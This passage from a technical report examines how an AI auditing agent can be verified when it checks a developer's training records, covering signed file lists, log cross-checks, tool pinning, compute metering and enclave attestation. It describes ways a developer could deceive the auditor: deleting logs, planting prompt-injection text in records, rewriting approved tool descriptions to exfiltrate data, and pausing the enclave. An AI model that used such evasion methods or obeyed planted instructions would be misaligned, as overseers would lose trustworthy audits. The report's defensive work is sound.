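The other three questions do not depend on the paper, so their answers should have stayed the same in the control run. Rowstron counted 18 changes among 63 answers, or 29%, and judged most of them borderline. But about half of the changes concerned whether the cryptography was correct, which sounds like a factual question. Some of the repositories apparently contained no cryptography, and the prototype called their cryptography incorrect in one run and correct in the next.

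Rowstron also gave the same questions to Gemini CLI, a coding agent with full access to the files. Its answers matched the prototype's on the first two questions for every repository but differed on 11 of the other 63. In the repository that lacked its central components, Gemini CLI found that the source files were empty, although the prototype had rated the code complete. The comparison is a weak check because both systems used Gemini models and Gemini CLI had access to the prototype's answers.

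The running question about graders is closer to Rowstron's first two questions than to the one about code quality. Nobody had altered the trial's repositories to deceive the agent, so the trial suggests only that an agent can answer such questions about honest records.

### What a file list fixed in advance proves

After signing the file list, the developer cannot edit a log in response to a question or show the agent one version of a file and keep another. Rowstron checked this with software that explores every possible sequence of messages in a model of the protocol, including those where the developer sends conflicting copies of the same file.

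But the hashes would still match if the developer had removed files before making the list, or if the files had been false from the start. For example, the training program might have sent the grader both the reasoning and the answer but logged only the answer.

Financial auditors check for *occurrence*, meaning that the recorded events happened, and *completeness*, meaning that every event was recorded. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that signatures and hash chains cannot establish completeness if the audited party writes all the records. In the running example, suppose the developer supplies logs of 40 training runs. It may have carried out only those 40, all of them clean, or it may also have carried out a 41st, in which a grader received the reasoning, and left it out of the logs. The files, hashes and signatures are the same in both cases, so a method that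 relies on them must give the same answer in both when asked whether a grader ever received the reasoning. YES would be wrong in the first case and NO would be wrong in the second, so the only answer that is never wrong is CANNOT TELL.

One genuine log entry showing that a grader received the reasoning is enough for YES, however many other files are missing, and a developer has little reason to forge evidence against itself. For NO, the overseer can either accept a narrow meaning, such as "no instance in the records supplied", or obtain evidence from outside the developer's control that the records are complete.

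The table applies this to things a dishonest developer might do.

| The developer's action | Would the file list expose it? | What else might |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a log after signing the list | Yes, if the agent opens the file | |
| Deletes a run's logs before signing | No | A cloud provider's record of jobs |
| Logs false grader inputs during training | No | A second log kept by another party |
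| Makes the search tool skip a folder | No, unless the agent opens one of its files and notices | A search tool inside the enclave |
| Plants text to steer the agent | No, but the list preserves the evidence | A second model reading the same files |

### Comparing records from different writers

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Hearsay* whether a careful reader could spot false records without outside help, using the records that scaffolds write about the agents they run. They first made one scaffold falsify its records in 28 runs, leaving out a message in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The scaffold's own hash chain verified every time, because it protects a record only from changes made after it is written.

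They then copied 115 honest records, changed each copy in one place, and asked AI models and people which copies looked altered. On other runs, they compared the scaffold's record with a separate program's log of the messages to and from the model and the processes that ran.

| Method | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
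| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |
| Comparison with the separate log | 97% (64 of 66) | 0% (0 of 84) |

The last row comes from a different set of runs, for which Dai and colleagues fixed the comparison rules in advance. Its false-alarm figure covers only the search for invented or changed entries. The search for missing entries flagged 15 clean records, but in those the scaffold had failed to record some of the model's messages.

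The comparison has weaknesses too. An AI attacker that knew the rules got 35 of 100 fabrications past the check by reusing genuine sentences from the record. After a one-line fix, all 50 attempts in the second round failed. In another experiment, the scaffold changed a failed test to a passed one before the model saw it, so the log of the model's messages also showed a pass. The process log revealed the change in all 11 cases because it had recorded that the test program ended with an error. The study covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and its method requires an honest party to keep the second log.

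An audit of training would need similar logs from parties the developer does not control. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider knows which jobs ran and for how long. The overseer could compare the provider's list with the training logs. A job that appears only in the list would suggest a hidden run, and one that appears only in the logs would suggest an invented run. But the list would not show what any grader received. To record those inputs, someone would have to place a small logging program between the training system and the grader before training started. Storing every grader input twice might be expensive, so the program could keep only hashes. The agent could later check that every logged input has a matching hash and every hash a matching input.

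When a developer owns its data centres, there are fewer outsiders to ask for records. Electricity records could show that a large run took place, but small runs would probably be hard to distinguish from the company's other work. Logs from another department help somewhat, since more people would have to cooperate to falsify both sets, but under Zhao's argument only records written by someone outside the audited party's control deserve full weight.

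If the developer deposits a hash of its logs with the overseer every day, it cannot rewrite last year's logs undetected when it hears that an audit is coming. It would have to falsify each day's logs that same day, without knowing what the overseer would later ask. Daily hashes still would not reveal events that were never logged.

### Live systems and return visits

The agent could connect to the systems the developer uses every day, such as the job scheduler, the code repository and the database of training results, instead of working on files the developer has prepared. These systems are harder to fake than prepared files because the developer's own staff rely on them. To hide a large training run from the scheduler's records, the developer would also have to hide the chips the run occupied, or engineers would keep trying to use them.

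With a live connection, the agent could also run experiments, such as Redwood Research's rewriting test on the developer's own grader, repeated to rule out random variation in the scores. The result would not depend on accurate logs, but the agent would still need to know that the grader it tests is the one used in training. Rowstron suggests a similar extension in which the developer supplies a program and the agent runs it inside an enclave.

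The contents of live systems change during the audit, so a file list fixed in advance soon goes out of date, and a later replay may not find the same data. The two sides could take a hashed snapshot at an agreed moment and let the agent compare it with the live system. Connecting an outside agent to live systems is also riskier for the developer. Read-only tools would protect those systems from accidental changes, but the grader experiment needs more than read access, so it should run on a separate copy.

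Even a live connection shows the agent only the systems it is connected to. The developer could run a second training cluster without disclosing it. A human auditor is better able to find one, because a person can walk through the building, interview engineers and ask why an invoice lists more chips than the scheduler shows. The evaluation organisation METR has placed a tester inside Anthropic, which is some precedent for such access. The agent could repeat the agreed checks between the auditor's visits, and the auditor could look for newly added systems on each visit.

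The auditor would learn some of the developer's secrets, but mapping the systems reveals less sensitive information than reading the training code. The auditor could learn that a cluster exists and how many chips it has without learning what methods the developer uses on it.

### Tools that change after approval

The developer could also change the tools rather than the records. Rowstron's agent calls its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. The standard allows the list of available tools to change. Under the standard, descriptions of a tool's behaviour are untrustworthy unless they come from a trusted server.

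*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use MCP, reports that the protocol has no built-in way to check whether a tool has changed since it was approved. In one example, an attacker waits until a security team has approved a file-reading tool, then rewrites the tool's description to include instructions for stealing data. The catalogue recommends signing tool definitions, storing their hashes, requiring new approval for each version and keeping a permanent log of changes. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes adding signatures and integrity checks for tool definitions to the protocol, but it is an individual draft, not an adopted standard, and was due to expire in September 2026.

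Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, ties an agent's credentials to its exact set of tools. The agent's certificate contains a hash of a list that gives each tool's name, version, code hash and permissions. At any time t, the system computes the same hash for the tools the agent currently has, and allows access only if

H(t) = H_certificate.

Adding, removing or altering a tool changes H(t), and the agent loses access until someone authorises the new set. Zhou argues that an agent needs this safeguard even if it runs in an enclave. Attestation may show that the agent's program is unchanged even though the program has picked up new tools while running. The signed configuration can prevent this by listing the permitted tools and requiring the scaffold to reject any others.

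If the system checks the tools only at the start of an audit, the developer can swap one partway through. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes a registry that recomputes the hashes of a tool's code and dependencies at every call, and aborts on a mismatch before the tool processes the request. This should add almost no time to an audit, since Zhou reports that verifying a whole certificate takes about 97 microseconds.

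A hash can't show what a tool does, just as it can't show how a model behaves. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about signatures, which prove who published a tool's exact code but not what that code does when it runs. The developer and the overseer therefore both have to read the code before they sign.

Tools on the developer's computers are harder to pin, because the developer also controls the program that computes the hash. The developer may also refuse to show the code of a proprietary log database. For closed-source tools, Zhou's scheme hashes only the public description (name, version and request format), so the developer could make the database skip one folder without changing the hash.

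The simplest solution is for the developer to run only a plain file server, whose output the agent can check against the file list. The search tool would run inside the enclave, where attestation covers it, and build its own index from the hashed files. This takes more storage and computing power, since the enclave has to process the whole collection.

If the collection is too large for that, the agent can test the developer's search tool. It could pick 60 files at random from the list, open each one and search for a distinctive phrase from it. If the tool skips 5% of the files, there is a 95% chance that at least one test fails. But if it skips only one file in 10,000, the chance is 0.6%, and a developer with a single incriminating file would need to hide only that one. Rowstron points out that the agent can also open a file and notice that an earlier search should have returned it, but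 this helps only if the agent has another reason to open the file.

### Prompt injection in the records

Everything the agent reads reaches the model as text, including instructions planted to mislead it. Telling the model to treat all records as evidence helps, but current models do not follow that rule reliably. Rowstron concludes that shielding the agent from planted text would make the audit worse, because the agent has to see the raw files to judge them.

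Rowstron's defence makes the attempt leave evidence. The developer has to plant the text before it signs the file list. When the agent reads the text, the text becomes part of the hash chain, which the developer also signs. The trick may still produce a clean result, but the developer will have signed proof of what it showed the agent. Rowstron considers this an acceptable trade-off for many uses, where the law or a contract offers a remedy if the auditor suspects cheating.

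That remedy works only if somebody looks at the evidence. A successful injection produces a clean answer, which gives the overseer no reason to investigate. In Rowstron's protocol, the detailed log is also encrypted with the developer's key, so the overseer would need the developer's cooperation or a court order to read it. A court order might compel a company in the overseer's own country, but it would not compel a rival state.

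The two sides could make discovery more likely by having the agent encrypt the log with a key that a third party holds and opening some logs at random. If they opened one log in ten and held an audit every three months, the chance of opening at least one log in two years would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. Whoever read the logs would see the developer's secrets, so the reader might have to be another AI model in an enclave.

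Planted text does not prove who planted it. Training data often includes web pages, some of which contain injection attempts by strangers. An employee could also have added the text without the company's knowledge. The overseer would have a stronger case if the text referred to the audit or a particular grader.

The scaffold can limit the damage from a planted instruction. For example, a fresh copy of the model could classify each of the 500 grader inputs in the compulsory sample without seeing the others. An instruction planted in one input could then change only that result, so the developer would have to plant text in every input it wanted to hide. The agent's search through the training code is harder to divide, because understanding one file often requires reading several others.

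Rowstron also suggests that the overseer ask the agent whether the files contain an injection attempt. A model that has just obeyed a planted instruction may judge this poorly, so a different model should answer. The sides could also keep the hashed files in sealed storage and have newer models read them in later years, since the developer can test its planted text only on models that already exist.

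## Setting and metering the compute budget

An agent that stops too early can miss evidence, even if it has complete records and accurate tools. The signed configuration therefore has to set both a minimum and a maximum amount of work for the agent, and the developer and overseer need a meter they both trust.

### What a budget can fix

| Quantity | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
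| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | Padded logs use them up |
| Processor hours | Time the chips spend on the agent | A faster chip does more in an hour |
| Elapsed time | Hours on the clock | A slow file server uses it up |
| Tool calls | Requests to open or search files | One call may return a line or a whole log |
| Parallel helpers | Copies of the model working at once | Each may get too little to finish anything |
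| Number of runs | Repetitions of the whole audit | Someone may pick the result they like |

The sample configuration allows 200 million tokens and 72 hours. The developer could reduce how many files the agent reads without breaking either limit. If a typical log file has 4,000 tokens, the agent can read at most 50,000 files. If the developer's software pads each log to ten times that length, the agent can read only 5,000. Slow file access would also reduce the number. At two seconds per file, an agent that opens files one at a time could open about 130,000 in 72 hours, but at a minute per file it could open only 4,320.

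A minimum number of tokens has a similar weakness. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025), a paper on companies that charge for reasoning their customers cannot see, describes how a company can inflate a bill by overstating the token count or by adding low-effort text to the reasoning. An agent could reach a minimum of 100 million tokens by rereading one file. The minimum should therefore also specify work the agent must do, such as reading the compulsory sample and all the grader code.

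### Ceilings and floors

The developer wants to cap the budget because an audit costs money, disrupts its work and exposes its secrets. Cost is probably the weakest of these reasons. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the same prices, a run of 200 million tokens would cost at most about $240. Even if running it in an enclave made it 21.7 times as expensive, as in the *Attestable Audits* prototype, it would cost about $5,200, which is little compared with the wages of a team of human auditors.

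Disruption and exposure are more serious. An agent that queries the job scheduler for three days may slow down the engineers who depend on the scheduler. Each additional file the agent reads may contain an unrelated secret, and a longer run gives anyone attacking the enclave more time. More reading can also produce more false alarms, as Dong found when an AI auditor read each function eight times.

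The overseer wants a minimum amount of compute because an agent that stops early finds less, and its NO looks the same as a NO from an agent that finished. The minimum matters only for a NO, because one genuine log entry is enough for a YES.

### What a larger budget buys

The strongest evidence for large budgets comes from security testing. AISI and the security firm Irregular gave agents far larger budgets than evaluators usually allow. In AISI's tests, the success rate rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled, and raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve roughly another 8% of the tasks.

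A follow-up, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, measures the gain by how long the tasks take a person. At 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing security tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. At 50 million, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. A simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with less than 30 million tokens.

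Larger budgets change results on other tasks much less. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised the budgets of six models on several benchmarks. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, compared breaking into test systems with investigating security logs, which is closer to auditing. The table shows the first study's averages across models and the second study's results for one model, DeepSeek v4 Flash.

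| Task | Change in budget | Change in score, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Research-level maths (McFadyen and colleagues) | 1 million to 10 million tokens | +11.7 |
| Expert exam questions (McFadyen and colleagues) | 64,000 to 5 million tokens | +11.9 |
| Software engineering (McFadyen and colleagues) | 16 million to 30 million tokens | +0.3 |
| Breaking into test systems (Kassianik and colleagues) | $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt | +10.3 |
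| Investigating logs (Kassianik and colleagues) | $2.10 to $4.20 per question | +0.9 |

In the log investigations, agents searched a fictional company's records to answer 31 questions about two attacks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% with about six tool calls per question, while DeepSeek v4 Flash, on the larger budget, made about 53 and scored 73.9%. Kassianik and colleagues found that extra money often paid for more searches after the agent had already missed the important field. But the exercise dates from 2017 and is public, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50% without searching any records, so the models had probably seen some of the answers. The questions also assumed that an attack had happened, whereas an auditing agent has to decide whether there is anything to find.

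AISI suspects that extra compute helps most where agents can check their work, such as when an attempted break-in either succeeds or fails. An auditing agent can check its work when it finds an entry proving a breach, but it gets no similar confirmation that it has searched enough to answer NO. A larger budget should therefore help it find difficult breaches, but on clean records it will spend much of the extra compute searching for breaches that don't exist.

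Too small a budget can cause an audit to miss unsafe behavior. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a language model that reviewed the recorded actions of other agents. It used an average of 47,800 tokens per run and flagged 81.5% of unsafe records and 11.8% of safe ones. A version that reviewed actions only when a trigger fired used 29% fewer tokens, but it flagged 37.0% of unsafe records and 13.2% of safe ones. Nobody had tuned the trigger, so it may have done worse because it skipped the wrong actions.

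### Choosing the numbers

An agent that runs out of tokens would not necessarily do better with more. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its limit on about 81% of the security tasks it failed, yet much larger simulated budgets barely improved its success rate. The developer and overseer should therefore run the agent on their seeded violations and clean controls with several budgets, such as 10, 50, 200 and 800 million tokens, and see where the detection rate stops rising. AISI is similarly trying to define "minimum informative budgets" for its own tests.

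Irregular's *cost per success*, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, is less suitable for setting an audit's budget. Suppose a $4 run finds 40% of violations and a $16 run finds 50%. This measure favors the $4 run, at $10 per violation found compared with $32, but an overseer would pay $12 more per audit to catch another tenth of the violations.

Testing with violations seeded in small projects will also make the necessary budget look too low, because real records are much larger. Estimating how long the search would take a skilled person gives a rough correction. In AISI's data on security and software tasks, an hour of skilled human work corresponds to millions of tokens, and a week's work to billions. If a skilled engineer would need a week to search the developer's records, 200 million tokens are probably too few.

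Parallel helpers can shorten an audit, but each needs enough tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that shared the same total budget. On exam questions, splitting the budget raised the success rate from 41.7% to 60.6%. On software and maths tasks, it raised the rate by only 3 to 6 percentage points, and only when the total budget was in the millions or tens of millions of tokens. A task counted as solved if any of the ten attempts was right. An auditor has no answer key to identify the right attempt, so each extra helper could also add a false alarm.

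### Metering inside an enclave

If the developer owns the machine, the overseer cannot rely on the machine's own record of how long the agent worked. Alder, Asokan and colleagues (2018), in *S-FaaS*, solved a commercial version of this problem. Their customers pay a stranger to run small programs and want proof that the bill is honest. The program runs in an Intel enclave together with the meter, which works as follows:

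1. A *worker* thread runs the program while a *timer* thread runs beside it on the same processor core.
2. The timer counts ticks, each lasting a fixed number of processor cycles, τ.
3. During each tick, it watches a piece of memory that the processor overwrites whenever the operating system interrupts the worker.
4. If that memory changes, the timer discards the unfinished tick and stops counting until the worker resumes.
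5. At the end, the enclave signs a report of the total time, τ, the memory used and the network traffic.

The report includes the average and maximum memory use, and the total over time, ∫ m(t) dt, where m(t) is the memory in use at time t. The program can also add a tag to the report, which an auditing agent could use for the hash of the signed configuration and the run number. Metering and signing made the test programs 5.3% to 6.3% slower.

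The meter can undercount the worker's processor time but is designed never to overcount it. This suits the overseer's floor, because the developer cannot claim to have supplied more time than it did. It suits the ceiling less well, but the developer controls the interruptions that cause undercounting, so the developer can only hurt itself by causing them. The meter also misses some ticks during ordinary interruptions, so the floor should leave a small margin.

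Alder and colleagues measured ordinary processors, but a large language model runs mostly on graphics chips. The meter would time the scaffold but not the model, so the agent also needs a token count. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Token Inflation* that an enclave that only counts tokens can sign an accurate count of text that the model never generated. A developer who ran the model outside the enclave could run it only briefly and submit filler to be counted. The model and the token counter should therefore run inside the same attested system.

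*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenProv, a billing system for agents whose calls pass through several companies. The user signs limits on tokens, attempts, retries and spending. Every call gets its own identifier, and both the sender and the receiver sign each handover. An auditor then matches the calls accepted by the model's provider one to one with the receipts, so nobody can bill a call twice or leave one out unnoticed. If required evidence is missing at the deadline, the audit counts as incomplete.

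TokenProv rejected all 1,600 forged bills in one test, even though the attackers could sign records with the companies' real keys. But when every company in the chain colluded to produce consistent false records, it accepted all 500 forged bills. A developer that runs the scaffold, the model and the log on its own machines could produce such records alone. At least one of the records therefore has to come from the enclave or from someone the developer does not control. The prototype also ran the accounting outside the enclave.

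### A host that starves the agent

The host still supplies an enclave's power, schedules its processor and carries every network message. Alder and colleagues note that the operating system can pause an enclave at any moment, for any length of time, and resume it without the program detecting the gap. The enclave cannot reliably check the time either, because the host can delay the answer.

The overseer can detect interruptions using its own clock. For example, it could send the enclave a new random number every ten minutes and require the enclave to sign and return it. There would be 432 exchanges over 72 hours, and a missing reply would show roughly when the agent was cut off. The host could still pause the enclave between exchanges and wake it just long enough to reply, so the overseer also needs the metered total at the end.

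These messages could leak secrets. If a compromised agent could choose between two forms of each reply, 432 replies would carry 432 bits, while Rowstron's limits on questions allow 80. An exact final count of up to 200 million tokens could carry nearly 28 bits. The replies should therefore have a fixed form, and the final report should state only whether the agent reached the floor.

None of this can make the developer turn the power back on. To allow for innocent failures, the agreement can permit a limited total of interruptions, such as six hours, and treat anything beyond that as a failed audit.

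### Repeated runs

A developer allowed to repeat the audit can submit whichever run missed the breach. If the agent finds a real breach in 60% of runs, the chance that at least one of five runs misses it is 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%. An overseer allowed to repeat the audit can likewise keep requesting runs until one raises a false alarm. If the agent raises a false alarm in 5% of runs on clean records, the chance of at least one in 20 runs is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

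Repeated runs can also be useful. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers tested an agent on a game in which it had to uncover a model's hidden objective. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent succeeded 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

The developer and overseer therefore have to agree on the number of runs and on how to combine the results. For five independent runs with the rates above:

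| Rule for answering YES | Finds a real breach | Raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One run only | 60% | 5% |
| At least one of five | 99% | 23% |
| At least two of five | 91% | 2.3% |
| At least three of five | 68% | 0.1% |

Two out of five does better than a single run on both counts. But if the agent always finds the same 60% of possible breaches and never finds the rest, five runs will find no more than a single run would. The developer and overseer can check for this by running the agent five times on each seeded violation. Each run needs a different random seed and a temperature above 0, because at the sample configuration's temperature of 0 the five runs would be nearly identical.

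Voting is less useful when the agent must cite a specific log entry that a second program can check. If the check removes nine out of ten false alarms and no real findings, requiring only one confirmed YES from five runs would find 99% of breaches, with a false-alarm rate of about 2.5%.

An agreed number of runs is of little use if the developer can hide some of them. The developer could defeat a counter in the enclave's own storage by copying the storage before a run and restoring the copy afterwards, which is called *rollback*. TokenProv relies on rollback protection and on an append-only ledger that rejects a second bill for the same authorisation. For an audit, the overseer could issue five numbered tickets, each of which starts one run, and record each ticket as used when issuing it, so that a run that never finishes still counts.

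The developer might also cut the power when it sees the agent open an incriminating folder. A restarted run should use the same seed and hashed files. The agent will then probably return to that folder, although rounding differences could send it elsewhere. The enclave should release only the combined answer, because five separate answers with three options each could reveal up to 7.9 bits, compared with 1.6 for one combined answer, and would show a developer in breach how reliably the agent detects it.

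For the audit of training on written reasoning, the two sides could replace the budget and the single run in the sample configuration with something like this:

```
"runs": 5,
"ceiling_per_run": {"tokens": 200000000, "hours": 72},
"floor_for_NO": ["compulsory sample", "all grader code",
   "50,000,000 tokens of further searching"],
"interruptions": "6 hours in total per run",
"seeds": "Draw five after the developer hands over
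   the hash of its records",
"restart": "Once per run, with the same seed",
"combine": "YES if any run cites a log entry that passes
   the check; otherwise NO if at least four runs
   answer NO; otherwise CANNOT TELL"
```

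## Proving by attestation that the agreed agent ran

The developer may own the machine that runs the audit, and a signed configuration does not stop the developer from starting a different agent there. Remote attestation lets both sides check which agent started before the developer hands over any records.

### One attested run

Suppose the audit of training on written reasoning takes place in the developer's data centre. A run could go as follows:

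1. *Build.* Each side builds the agent's software from the agreed source code and computes the measurement that an enclave would record when starting it. If the two values match, they become the reference value.
2. *Start.* The developer starts the enclave. The processor hashes the software and its startup settings while loading them, which produces the measurement M.
3. *Create a key pair.* The software in the enclave generates a private key, sk, which never leaves the enclave, and a matching public key, pk.
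4. *Challenge.* The developer and the overseer each send the enclave a new random number, n.
5. *Report.* The processor signs a report for each of them, containing M, their random number and the hash of pk.
6. *Check.* Each side checks that the signature traces back to the chipmaker, that the report contains the random number it just sent, and that M equals the reference value.
7. *Release the key.* The developer sends the key to its encrypted records in a form that only the enclave can open.
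8. *Sign the result.* The agent does its work, and the enclave signs the answer with sk.

The report in step 5 is

Report = Sign_chip(M ‖ n ‖ Hash(pk)),

where ‖ joins values end to end and Sign_chip uses a key that belongs to the processor. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* has a timestamp where this formula has the hash of pk. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, include the hash of a public key, which ties later messages to the enclave that produced the report. For the audit, the signed result could be

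Result = Sign_sk(C ‖ H_files ‖ ticket ‖ answer),

where C is the hash of the signed configuration, H_files is the hash of the developer's file list, and the ticket is the number the overseer issued for this run. The overseer can then follow the signatures from the chipmaker to the answer. The chipmaker certifies the processor's key, that key signs the report, the report contains the hash of pk, and pk verifies the result.

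The random number prevents the host from reusing an old report. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes how Meta's system for summarising WhatsApp messages inside enclaves originally lacked one. An attacker who broke into an enclave once could have kept its report and keys and impersonated it indefinitely. The system also relied on the patch level reported by the firmware itself, so outdated firmware with known vulnerabilities could have passed as current. Meta fixed both problems before launch. In an audit, each side should likewise take the patch level from the chipmaker's certificate.

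The developer and overseer should also check with each other that they have the same hash of pk. Two enclaves that start with the same software have the same M, so the developer could start two and show each side a different one. That would give the developer an extra run that the overseer does not know about.

Step 7 can use a standard method known as key encapsulation. From pk, the developer generates a secret key k and a locked copy of it, c:

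(k, c) = Encapsulate(pk).

The developer encrypts the records with k and sends them to the enclave together with c. The enclave recovers k = Decapsulate(sk, c). If somebody had started a different agent, M would be wrong and the developer would not send c. This protects little on the developer's own machine, which already held the records, but it matters if a cloud company or the overseer owns the machine. The overseer can use the same method to send the enclave questions it wants to hide from the developer.

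Commercial services already do parts of this. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, generates a key pair inside the enclave and ties the public key to fresh evidence for each challenge. It also offers a version where an outside service checks the evidence, then issues and periodically renews a token. Two parties that distrust each other would do better with direct challenges, because using the token means they must also trust the outside service.

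### Building the same software twice

Step 1 is the easiest to neglect. If the overseer gets the reference value from the developer, a matching measurement proves only that the enclave started whatever the developer had measured. Each side has to compute the value itself from source code it has read. This requires a *reproducible* build, meaning that the same source code produces bit-for-bit identical software on both sides' computers.

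Few projects achieve this. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) examined 115 enclave applications from cloud marketplaces and a public list of open-source projects. Of these, 88 lacked the source code, the reference measurement or both. The researchers compiled 25 of the remaining 27 and reproduced the measurement of 10, three of them only with the developers' help. For the other 91% of the applications, an outsider cannot connect the attestation to any source code.

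The causes were mostly mundane. One Microsoft framework produced the right measurement only when the researchers built it in a folder with the same name as Microsoft's. Another project needed the exact operating system and library versions of its original build. Two programs created a new security certificate during every build, so no two builds could match. Eleven teams never replied, and a hash does not show which bit differs.

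Build tools designed to pin every dependency help make projects reproducible. Among non-academic projects, three of the seven that used such tools were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 that specified no build system. Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 developers, 10 of whom said they neither prioritised nor considered reproducibility.

The two sides of an audit are in a better position, because they can choose the build tools before anybody writes the agent. They should do a trial build well before the audit. If they discover only on the day of the audit that their builds produce different values, the overseer cannot tell whether the cause is a harmless timestamp or a hidden change, and the developer can use the mismatch as a reason to delay. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) points out that reproducibility provides security only if independent parties rebuild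 the software and compare the results. The developer and the overseer have good reason to do this because their interests are opposed.

If the whole agent is too hard to reproduce, the two sides can use an *attested build* instead. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a system that compiles software inside an enclave. It records the source version, dependencies, compiler and hash of the output, and puts the hash of that record into a signed attestation report. The two sides then need to reproduce only the build system, which they can use for every later version of the agent. But Imamura notes that a malicious compiler inside the attested builder would defeat the scheme. A hardware flaw could also undermine both the build and the audit.

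The developer and overseer should publish each approved version in a *transparency log*, a public list whose keeper can add entries but cannot change or remove them unnoticed. WhatsApp's enclaves use one that Cloudflare keeps. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), the app compares an enclave's measurement with the log before sending anything, and the log covers programs and model weights. Meta therefore cannot give one user a special version without leaving a public trace.

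In an audit, the two signatories already know the reference value, so a log would mainly serve everyone else. If a treaty had 20 members, the other 18 could check that the same agent audited every developer. The entry could consist of C and the reference value, which would reveal nothing about the prompt or the questions. The log could also list versions the sides have withdrawn because of a flaw. Newer AMD processors help enforce such withdrawals because they give the enclave an elapsed-time counter that the host cannot influence. Meta sets this clock from an authenticated time source at startup and uses it to reject expired software.

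### Covering the weights with a hash tree

The measurement records what the enclave started with, but a model's weights usually load from disk afterwards. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts language models in enclaves, covers them with a *hash tree*, also called a Merkle tree. For a model of 60 GB, it works like this:

1. Divide the weights into blocks of 4 KB (4,096 bytes). This gives about 15 million blocks, or 14.65 million more exactly.
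2. Hash each block. These 32-byte hashes are the leaves of the tree.
3. Join the hashes in groups of 128, which fill another 4 KB block, and hash each group. About 114,000 hashes remain.
4. Repeat until one hash is left. The next rounds leave 895, then 7, then 1.

The last hash, the *root*, is 32 bytes long. Changing one bit of the weights changes the hash of its block, then the hash of its group, and so on up to the root. The two sides compute the root from their own copies of the weights and put it in the enclave's startup settings, which the processor measures. M then depends on every weight, even though none has loaded yet.

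Whenever the software that runs the model reads a block, the operating system inside the enclave hashes the block and follows the tree up to the root. This takes five hashes, one for the block and four for the groups above it. If the root does not match, the read fails and the model never receives the altered block. The operating system is part of M, so the host cannot turn off this check without changing the measurement.

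A single hash of the whole file would be simpler, but if the enclave checked it once and read the file again later, the host could change the file on disk in between. *Attestable Audits* avoids this by copying the entire model into the enclave's protected memory and hashing it there, so the enclave needs enough memory to hold the model.

The tree adds 32 bytes for every 4,096 bytes of weights, which is about 0.8%, or roughly 470 MB here. Tinfoil took four minutes to package a 183 GB model. On fast drives, checking every block made initial loading about 80% slower, but the model then ran at full speed from GPU memory. This overhead is negligible for an audit that lasts up to 72 hours, so the two sides should enter the tree's root as the weights' hash in the signed configuration.

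### Instructions, tools and budget

The instructions and tool definitions are small enough to hash in full. Tinfoil's *Attestation architecture* describes a startup sequence that an auditing agent could copy. The processor measures the firmware, the core of the operating system, and a startup command containing the hash of a configuration file. The startup software then reads that file from disk and checks it against the hash.

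For an auditing agent, the startup command would contain C. A small program in the enclave would hash the signed configuration and stop if the result was not C. It would then load the system prompt, the chat template and each tool, and check each one against its hash in the configuration. Meta's system is a precedent for treating instructions this way. NCC Group (2025), a security firm that assessed the system for Meta, reports that the public log contains hashes of the prompts as well as the enclave software.

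The document states the budget as a plain number, so changing 200 million tokens to 20 million would change C, and with it M. But a hash only protects the number from unnoticed changes. The scaffold has to count the tokens and enforce the limit, so both sides have to read that part of its code.

The signed configuration cannot contain the reference value, because M depends on C and C depends on the whole document. The two sides therefore have to compute the reference value after they finish the document, and sign that value separately. Two enclaves that check each other have a similar circular dependency. Suppose the overseer's question-writing model runs in a separate enclave and may send questions only to the agreed agent, which accepts questions only from that model. If each program contained the other's measurement, changing one program would require changing the other, without end. *Bootstrapping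 Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) has each enclave compute the other's reference value using reproducible builds. Its prototype shows that two Amazon enclaves can do this, but does not include the full exchange of reports.

Anything the enclave loads without a check can defeat the attestation. In WhatsApp's system, Trail of Bits found settings that loaded after the measurement. An insider at Meta could have used them to run malicious code in the enclave, and the attestation report would still have looked valid. Meta now restricts what those settings can contain.

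Some enclaves can also record what they load after the start. As Imamura describes, Linux can log the hash of each file that programs open and add it to a protected register. For the i-th file, the register changes from rᵢ₋₁ to

rᵢ = Hash(rᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hash(fileᵢ)).

Software can extend the register but cannot return it to an earlier value, so nobody can remove an entry from the log without causing a mismatch between the two. The overseer can compare the log with the files in the signed configuration. This would reveal a tool that the agent acquired partway through its run, which is the problem Zhou warns about, but not harmful text in a file the agent was allowed to read.

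### What the checks catch

| The developer's action | What exposes it |
|---|---|
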